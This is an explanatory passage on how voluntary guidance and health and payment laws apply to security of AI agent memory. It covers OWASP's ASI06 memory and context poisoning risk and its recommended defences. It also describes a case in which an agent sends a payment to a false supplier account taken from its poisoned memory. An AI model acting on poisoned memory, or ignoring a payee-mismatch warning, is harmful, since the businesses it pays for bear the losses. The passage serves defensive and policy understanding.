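Most specific guidance on agent memory is voluntary. OWASP, for example, can't penalise companies that ignore its guidance. Its list of the ten main security risks for agents includes memory and context poisoning, under the code ASI06. *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, recommends checking content before storage, separating memories by user and organisation, and scoring entries by provenance. It also advises letting unverified entries lose weight over time and having a person review high-risk memories before the agent uses them. According to Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory*, OWASP released free software called Agent Memory Guard in June 2026 to help apply its guidance.

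Health and financial laws impose mostly general duties. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals, insurers and many of their contractors to assess risks to electronic patient information, control access to it and record activity in the systems that hold it. These duties would presumably cover an agent's memory if it contains patient information. The rule predates such agents and doesn't specify how to check, label or expire their memories.

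European payment law requires banks to tie the customer's approval of most online payments to the exact amount and recipient. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it doesn't. That warning could expose a false supplier account that an agent took from its memory, unless the agent is free to ignore it.

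American law limits what consumers lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, but gives businesses much less protection. A company whose own agent sends the payment may struggle to argue that the transfer was unauthorised. The company would then bear the loss, which at least gives the party that controls the agent a reason to protect it.
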